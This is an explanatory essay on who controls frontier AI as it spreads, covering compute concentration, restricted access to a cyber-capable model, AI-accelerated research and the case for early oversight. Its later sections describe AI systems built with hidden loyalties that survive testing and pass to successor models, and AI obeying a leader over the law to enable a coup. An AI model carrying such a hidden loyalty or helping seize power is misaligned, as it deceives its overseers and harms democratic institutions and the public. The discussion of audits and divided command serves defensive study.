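# Who controls powerful AI as it spreads, and the case for early oversight

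## The case for early oversight in outline

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and choose what the systems learn to do, who may use them and on what terms. Some researchers, officials and company executives argue that outside bodies should set up checks on these developers soon, because whoever controls the technology may gain power that courts, voters and competitors will struggle to limit later. AI abilities also spread to rival firms and other countries, and eventually to private individuals. This raises separate questions about who controls AI once it has spread and who could keep track of it.

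### Terms

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its *weights*, which a developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run and modify the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access through their own online services or licensed partners. Such models are called *closed*. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, and the developer cannot retrieve the copies.

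*Capability* means what a system can do in practice, such as writing a program or finding a flaw in one. A *frontier model* has general capability at or near the highest reached so far. Training one takes a great deal of *compute*, which can mean either computing capacity or the number of operations in a training run. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure a stock of chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. Lawmakers use *compute thresholds*, which apply legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of operations.

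*Spread*, which scholars call diffusion, is the growth in the number of actors who can build, run or use a given capability. It happens when a rival trains a comparable model, when outsiders obtain a model's weights, or through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires some of the stronger model's capability. The *capability lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance in one group of models and its first appearance in another. If a capability first appeared in closed models in January and in open-weight models in September, the lag was eight months.

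*Control* is the ability to decide how to build an AI system, who may use it, for what, and when to withdraw it. A few people have *exclusive access* when only they can use the strongest systems. A *chokepoint* is a supply or service that many depend on and few provide, so its provider can cut others off. *Monitoring* means gathering information on who has which capabilities and how they use them. *Oversight* is outside scrutiny of those who control AI, with some power to require changes. An agency that collects incident reports but cannot order changes is monitoring, not overseeing.

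### The argument and what would break it

Set out in steps, the case for early oversight looks like this:

1. The strongest capability appears first in few hands.
2. Holding it gives power over others.
3. Later, either the holders can resist checks or the capability has spread beyond the reach of any check.
4. Oversight is therefore easier to establish early.

The fourth step, the conclusion, is modest. Early oversight could be easier than late oversight and still be very hard, and the argument does not settle what form oversight should take. Each step also needs its own support. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out about long causal arguments on AI risk in general, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

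Premise 1 would be false if many developers reached each new level of capability at about the same time. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes one way this could happen. Training a frontier model is expensive, but more firms can afford to let a finished model compute for longer on each task. If progress came to depend more on this extra computing time, the number of companies at the frontier could grow quickly.

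Premise 2 depends heavily on the meaning of "power". In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define it as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Capability alone does not give an actor this power. A company with the best model in the world has little power over a hospital that can switch to another supplier next month. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, finds concentrated power most problematic where the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change provider or obtain a review. The premise is weaker where they can do these things. It can still hold when a developer sells to everyone, because Stead and Hobbs also count it as power concentration when a developer makes its systems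 widely available but captures almost all of the economic benefit.

Premise 3 offers two alternatives, so it fails only if neither comes true. That would happen in a plausible future where a few developers still obey the courts, lose customers to one another, and depend on a chokepoint that governments can use. This future becomes less likely if AI systems speed up AI research so much that one developer pulls far ahead of the rest. 80,000 Hours takes that possibility seriously, but grants that the acceleration might never start, or might peter out and let the others catch up.

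The main evidence that powerful AI could spread is how little hardware it takes to run. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but a single cluster of only a few can then run it. It is also prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy of a trained model has been deleted. A government that acts before training therefore has to watch only a few very large sites, while one that acts afterwards has to watch far more hardware. The paper adds that the gap between the hardware needed for training and for running a model reflects current methods and may narrow. If the strongest models came to need large data centres just to run, this evidence would be much weaker.

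The two halves are also in tension. Once everybody has a capability, it no longer gives anyone an advantage, so premise 2 stops applying to it. Someone who worried only about concentrated power would have reason to welcome that. But both halves can be true at once, because the leading developers keep building new capabilities that only they have while their older ones spread.

The conclusion could fail even if all three premises were true. Early rules may address the wrong problems, and a visible accident may later create political will that is missing now. An overseer who decides which people get the strongest models would also hold considerable power. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the most pressing problems, but for now advises most people to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

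### Too few hands or too many

Premise 3 joins two fears that people often conflate: that too few people control AI, and that too many people have it, including some who will use it to do harm. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in his own name, calls the resulting choice "control vs. distribution". Fear of misuse leads to limits on access to frontier models, open-weight release and research publication. Fear of concentrated power leads to wide access and more transparency about what governments and developers do with AI. A third fear, that AI systems will escape human direction, tends to produce the same limits as the fear of misuse.

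Barak thinks neither extreme would end well, and he would balance them differently for different capabilities. In computer security, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, so he would put at least as much effort into equipping defenders as into blocking attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees restrictions on models as a way to gain time for other defences.

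Computer security also provides the clearest example of how the remedy for one fear can worsen the other. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose frontier model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Defenders can repair such a flaw once they know about it, but attackers can use it if they find out first.

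Anthropic acted on the fear that powerful AI would spread to too many people. It did not release the model generally. Instead it gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It hoped they would repair their systems before attackers got similar models.

This gave more grounds for the other fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, points out that although Anthropic consulted the US government, it alone was in effect deciding who got one of the most advanced cyber capabilities yet developed. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, credits the company with trying to act responsibly but objects that a private firm was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure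 to defend first. The essay also argues that models of this kind work best on widely used software that resembles their training data, and that finding flaws in medical devices, industrial control systems or regional banking software takes a specialist working alongside the model. Fifty companies cannot replace all those specialists, while an attacker needs expertise in only one such field.

Releasing Mythos to everyone would have given it to attackers on the same day as defenders. Nolan reports that some security experts and open-source developers wanted a general release so that every defender could use the model. As late as June, Anthropic conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

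It is debatable how exclusive the capability was. The security firm AISLE found that small, freely available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. However, its researchers already knew where the flaws were and gave the models the relevant code, whereas Mythos searched whole programs by itself. Part of the skill had evidently spread already, but not the harder part. By the end of April, OpenAI had also announced a cyber model that it would withhold from the general public. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It added about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so with access, and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October it introduced three tiers of access that security teams could apply for, so many more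 defenders could hope to use the model, though Anthropic still set the conditions.

### Four things that can concentrate

"Concentration" can refer to at least four different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study with 272 international experts, defines the risk of power centralisation with particular reference to those who have "access to or ownership of" powerful AI systems. Access and ownership often lie with different people.

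*Ownership of chips* is the most visible form of control. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs. *Use of chips* differs from ownership, since an owner can rent its chips to a developer that has few of its own. *Access to models* means being able to use a given system, whoever owns the hardware it runs on. The *right to decide* covers what to build, whom to admit, and when to stop.

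In the Mythos case, participants could reach the model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three large owners of hardware hosted the model, but Anthropic decided who could use it. A participating bank had access but no say over who else got it. CEPA's *What's the best way to defend against AI hacking?* raises the further question of who decides whether, when and to whom to disclose a flaw when a private company controls the model that found it.

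The remedies therefore differ. If a competition authority broke up the ownership of chips, a developer's access rules would stay the same. A law guaranteeing every hospital access to the best models would not give hospitals a say in what the next model should be able to do. No single party holds the right to decide, either. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that frontier AI has no single centre of control, and it directs its proposals to large investors and to the banks, courts and hospitals that deploy the systems, as well as to the laboratories. A hospital can still stop a model's wrong decision before anyone acts on it if it employs someone who can notice the error, but an agreement among the frontier laboratories would not bind developers outside it.

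### A worry on both sides

AI developers, like their critics, have voiced concern about concentrated power. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it obtained over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". This second promise covers uses that OpenAI enables but doesn't limit the power that OpenAI itself may hold, and "unduly" leaves room for judgement about how much is too much. To prevent a race without time for safety precautions, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Keeping that promise might make development safer, but it would leave one fewer independent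 developer, which could concentrate power further.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he "used to worry a lot" about AI concentrating power in one or a handful of people or companies, and that he now expected it to raise the abilities of people broadly, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript*. By April 2026 the concentration of power was again a central concern for him. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a "small handful of companies" would hold power in the future or people would hold it in a decentralised way, and that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone. He was thus asking for both wider access and a wider right to decide. He also acknowledged that OpenAI might at times have to give up some of its users' freedom for the sake of resilience.

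In August 2026 Altman went further on David Senra's podcast. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that he worried a few companies or people would end up controlling AI and nobody else would have a say in how it affects society. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. He also feared that AI might escape human control, but thought this fear could itself lead to rule by a few, because people who feel they need to protect the world become willing to trade "a lot of liberty for safety".

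Wheatley thought the remark was aimed at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has called for stronger government regulation. Altman and Amodei both run companies that the argument is about, and their positions suit their businesses, since OpenAI has released two open-weight models and Anthropic none. Their statements are better evidence that the concern is widespread than that any of the premises is true. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* presents Altman as opposed to all government regulation of AI. But Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, reports that three weeks later he welcomed a federal AI safety framework. This suggests that his disagreement with Amodei is over how far the state's powers should reach.

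## Why the strongest AI starts with a few developers

The strongest AI capability appears first among a few developers (Premise 1) for several reasons that reinforce one another. Training a frontier model is very expensive, though running one more copy of it is cheap. The chips are scarce, and few firms can pay for them in bulk. Customers' fees help pay for the next model, and AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors.

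### High fixed costs and cheap copies

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gave an early economic account. A developer has to pay for compute, data and skilled staff before it can sell anything, but once the model exists, each further answer costs little. If developing the model costs F, computing one answer costs c, and the developer sells q answers, its average cost per answer is F/q + c. If F is $1 billion and c is one cent, a developer that sells 10 billion answers must charge 11 cents for each to break even, while one that sells a trillion must charge only 1.1 cents. A newcomer with an equally good model but few customers would lose money at the larger firm's price.

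Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than several could. Vipra and Korinek found that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly. One company can also adapt a single model to many uses for less than separate companies would spend building a model for each. They were arguing against a leaked memo in which a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant barrier against competitors. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, partly because Meta and others were giving models away, but thought the market at the frontier might settle on one producer or a small number.

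Running costs are large in total, even if each answer is cheap. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between serving them and developing new models, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs and progress. If costs divide the same way, doubling sales would cut the average cost by only a quarter, less than in the invented example above, because half of the total cost rises with use.

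Most of the fixed cost comes from work other than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and it sees the same pattern at other developers. A challenger that could afford only the final run would lack what the leaders learned from their experiments about how to do one.

### Scarce chips and their owners

Frontier developers compete for the same limited supply of chips. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Chinese developers also face US export rules.

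Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimated these shares from chip sellers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, it ran simulations that varied the uncertain inputs and used the median result as its headline figure.

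The data leave out chips smuggled into China, and a significant minority of chips belongs to owners the group could only label "other". The group usually counts a chip when the seller records the revenue, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches it on. Counting in H100-equivalents also ignores how a chip's real performance varies with the task. These limitations don't look large enough to overturn the finding that five firms own most of the world's AI compute, but they do affect more precise claims. Stead and Hobbs credited over two-thirds of world capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, but Epoch AI puts Meta's share at roughly a tenth, which leaves those three with about 60% at most.

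### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google and Meta own enormous fleets of chips, but both use many of them to choose advertisements and posts, and Google rents out others. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that develops the Grok models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of a second site. Ownership figures would still count those chips as SpaceX's.

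In September 2026 Epoch AI therefore published separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Where possible, it estimated the number of chips from the electrical power of each developer's data centres. It filled gaps using financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large sites. Only OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The table gives the estimates for December 2025. Its last two columns are calculated from the medians.

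| Developer | Compute used, median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five's total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
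| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 2,219 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have had more. Those for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and everything else.

The last column adds up to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration when they review mergers. Squaring the shares makes large ones count for more, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. The five developers score about 2,220. Under the merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The threshold in their 2010 guidelines was 2,500, so the same score would then have counted as moderately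 concentrated. If Google DeepMind's use were at the top of its interval and the others at their medians, the score would be about 2,450.

The comparison is unreliable because these are shares of the five developers' combined compute, not of the world's. Five firms always score at least 2,000, even with equal shares, so counting only five guarantees a result above 1,800. If the world had 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, Epoch AI's reference estimate for the end of 2025, the five would together contribute only about 325 points to a worldwide index, and other users would add an unknown amount. Competition authorities also apply the index to sales in a market, whereas compute is something a firm buys. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that none of the five had far more compute than the others.

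### Capital, and customers who pay for the next model

Few companies can raise enough money to build the strongest AI. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year and told investors to expect similar growth in 2026. This spending already absorbs most of their operating profits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before.

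Developers without large profits of their own have had to find partners that have them. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and that Google's parent, Alphabet, had invested in Anthropic. Both investors also develop AI and rent out chips, so the same firm can own part of a developer, rent chips to it and compete with it.

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a collapse in AI spending like the railway busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

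*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes a cumulative advantage in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money buys more infrastructure. Revenue is growing fast enough for this to matter within a single year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covered. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI reports that the company's spending on compute was set to double from about $3 billion that quarter to $6 billion the next.

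Anthropic's rise also counts against the idea that this circle keeps the first company to start in the lead. Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader in mid-2023. By Todd's figures, Anthropic then grew about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Anthropic could grow that fast because its models won customers. A newcomer without a competitive model lacks the revenue to join the frontier group, but differences in revenue can still change the order of the companies already in it.

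### AI that speeds up AI research

A better model can also help its developer build the next one, which could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival that is progressing at the same pace. If AI then doubles only the leader's pace, after a year the lead will have grown to 18 months of progress at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace of both, the lead will still be six months of progress at the old pace, which the rival can now cover in three months.

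The most detailed outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

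METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that scores on that index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

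Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but readers must largely take its word for this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say whether they depended on removed material, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya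 Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the missing material includes the reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause.

The same problem had affected an earlier Anthropic document. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's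 July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A few days later Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

How far a leader could pull ahead depends on what it takes to speed up AI research. Research needs labour, which AI can supply, and compute to test ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Better models also come from bigger training runs, so she estimates that discoveries must come two to three times as fast to double overall progress, which takes four to nine times as much labour. Because the easy discoveries are running out, she thinks it may now take about ten times as much.

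In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute as they become more productive. His formula makes software progress proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling progress would then take about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubled. Once he allows for extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If Tadepalli is right, a leader cannot pull far ahead through better software alone. It must also keep obtaining chips, which rivals want and outsiders can partly count.

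Both models also help explain why large increases in AI-written code do not translate directly into faster progress. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents have made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Even if he is right, overall progress would speed up less than researchers do, because experiments still take compute.

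The models' abilities may also be a limit. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and a choice of research direction is harder to check. If people must still make those choices, they will slow the loop down, though better models could remove this limit too.

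### Signs that no one has run away

The leading developers have so far stayed close in capability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index at its release, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's model led in mathematics by the index's measure, but Anthropic's led in software engineering, 167 to 164. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon level with Fable 5.1 at 166, just behind two models tied for first. Fable 5.1's score rose two points between these publications, as much as it had trailed GPT-6 Astra by in the first.

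By November two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level at the top of the index. One developer can still have a real lead in a particular kind of work when the overall scores are close. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared the two on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Astra scored 17 percentage points below Fable, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

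These results also suggest that compute alone doesn't decide who leads. By the median estimates, Anthropic used about a third less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but its models kept up. Meta used almost as much as Anthropic, yet in May Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. A developer needs compute to compete, but people and methods matter as well.

In the same May analysis, Epoch AI judged that the five frontier developers probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025. The September medians come to 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in Epoch's reference estimate of compute in operation. If chips took six months rather than three to go into service, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five would have had just over half. The rest of the world's AI compute serves smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems for recommendations,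 biology or robotics. Much of it could in principle train a rival to the leading models, if someone gathered enough chips in one place and paid for them.

That reserve may shrink quickly. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would double their share in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production did. This would slow their progress, but by then few chips would be left for anyone else.

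### What unreleased models hide

Public comparisons cover the models that developers choose to show. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this score with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for a later model, Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 because it was specialised for internal work, was too dangerous, or would have helped competitors.

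Internal models can change estimates of how fast AI is progressing, as well as how capable it is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise the old pace. Including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Developers can also run their own models with far more compute than customers can buy, so even a publicly available model may achieve more inside the company that made it.

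Public models show only the minimum capability each leading developer has. Their near-tie therefore doesn't show how far apart the developers' internal models are, and developers use those internal models for research on the next generation. An evaluator would need access to several developers' internal models at about the same time to measure that gap. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic.

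## How control of AI becomes power over people and institutions

Premise 2 is that holding the strongest AI gives power over others, even when they resist. People inside institutions resist mainly by refusing, as when soldiers disobey an order or officials delay carrying it out. If AI can do the work of those who refuse, whoever controls the AI no longer needs them.

### Why rulers need other people

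Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of this mechanism. It begins by observing that even dictators depend on other people to fight, administer and produce. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, yet mature democracies have rarely seen even an attempt. The paper attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Anyone who wants to overthrow such a state must find enough people willing to help.

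AI workers could replace these helpers. The authors mean systems that beat the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they thought such systems were far beyond anything that existed, but plausible within five or ten years. AI has since come closest to this in hacking, as Mythos showed, while the robots remain a forecast. But a coup would not require a fully automated army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stood aside.

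### Systems that obey the leader first

A president or chief executive could gain power through AI systems that put his or her orders above everything else, including the law. This would work only if institutions had given AI enough of their important work. Soldiers and civil servants could then no longer stop the leader by refusing to cooperate, because the leader would not need them. Forethought is especially concerned about bodies such as electoral commissions, which exist to restrain the executive and could hardly do so if systems loyal to the executive did their work.

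An army might buy such systems without wanting to help a coup. In one hypothetical scenario, the armed forces rush to deploy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. They train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. The head of state has a legitimate claim to command, and it isn't obvious what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about whether an order is lawful. When the scenario was written, armed forces avoided this problem by making human operators responsible for legality, but full automation would remove those operators.

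Forethought proposes that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. Developers would also write limits on use into their contracts with governments, which a government cannot change by itself. Armed forces would divide command so that no individual directs enough military AI to seize the state. Orders might need approval from several senior officials, and judges might have a veto. Divided command looks like the stronger protection. A rule about lawful orders is least clear in a constitutional crisis, when it matters most, and divided command can work even if an AI system misjudges the law.

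### Hidden loyalties

An AI system might serve someone without its owner's knowledge. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is a senior executive at a leading developer. The executive would have to build this loyalty into the system without colleagues noticing, the loyalty would have to survive testing, and a government or army would then have to rely on the system. In April 2025, Forethought judged that such a plan would probably fail at the first step. Researchers had trained models to deceive users about their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Doing the same to a prominent model would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have found out.

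If AI takes over AI research, there may be no human colleagues left to discover that an executive has built a hidden loyalty into a system. Engineers would then be the first to lose the ability to refuse, and outsiders would lose their best chance of a warning. The executive could have each generation of systems build the same loyalty into the next. Buyers, such as armies, would later lose the ability to refuse too, because they couldn't detect the loyalty in the systems they were offered.

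The main proposed safeguard is an audit for hidden objectives by independent experts who can examine the model's inner workings and training data. Two other proposals are internal security rules that bind the developer's senior executives and the use of AI from several independent developers by armed forces. An audit at the time of purchase may come too late if the developer's internal systems already have a hidden loyalty, so auditors would need to start much earlier.

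Auditors would also need good enough tools. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that if one company were far ahead, only its own systems might be powerful enough to vet its products, and their assessments would be biased. This is less of a problem for now because the leading developers are close in capability, so an auditor could use a rival's model.

### Sole use of the strongest systems

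Exclusive access could give a few people power even if no ministry or army used AI widely. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer could run millions or billions of copies of an expert-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Someone with sole use of this workforce could plan political strategy better than any opponent, or secretly carry out research that would once have taken thousands of staff. Their lead would have to be wide enough that other people's AI offered no real defence, and last long enough to exploit. Forethought agrees that different groups could still keep one another in check if everyone had these capabilities.

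Such a gap can open inside a company as well as between companies. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. As models become more dangerous, a developer may restrict its employees' access for safety reasons while its chief executive, or a senior government official, insists on unrestricted use. Once AI does the research, few employees need access. The rest can no longer delay a project by refusing to work on it, and they may not know enough about it to alert anyone.

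Forethought proposes that, ideally, the public should have access to AI's general abilities, such as planning and analysis. Where that is too dangerous, many employees, auditors and members of both the executive and the legislature would get access instead. Developers would also disclose what their internal models can do and how they use their compute.

This safeguard conflicts with efforts to prevent misuse more directly than audits or divided command do. Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos addressed the risk of misuse but gave a small group an advantage.

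The dangers also reinforce one another. An executive with obedient AI staff and sole use of the best research systems could give AI systems hidden loyalties that outsiders cannot detect. A system with a hidden loyalty could do its best work only for the person it secretly serves, so that person would have exclusive access to its full abilities even if it were on general sale.

The authors admit that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because removing some of them would require other people's consent. They also think many people would seize power only if they happened to get an easy chance. That is plausible, but hard to test before such a chance arises.

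### Losing leverage without a coup

Most people could lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need people's work, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Workers are also consumers, so if AI did most of the work, their wages would no longer fund that spending.

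States depend on citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police who may refuse orders, and for officials and judges who apply the law with some discretion. AI could reduce each kind of dependence. Suppose, for example, that a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending, and a general strike halves those taxes. The government loses 40% of its revenue and has good reason to negotiate. If AI companies instead paid 90% of the revenue and kept running through the strike, halving the other 10% would cost the government only 5%.

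Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest real comparison. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, named their theory after the "resource curse", in which governments neglect their citizens because the state's money comes from natural resources. Drago told the Limitless Podcast that the intelligence curse is a set of incentives and does not guarantee that powerful people will stop caring about everyone else.

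Norway is a counterexample, since it is both rich in oil and democratic. Hadshar considers two explanations. One is that Norway had strong democratic institutions before the oil money arrived, which suggests that established democracies could also cope with AI money. The other is that Norway depends less on oil, which by her rough figures provides 30% of its revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If the second explanation is right, Norway's example is little reassurance about AI, because she expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually. There are too few cases to show which explanation is right.

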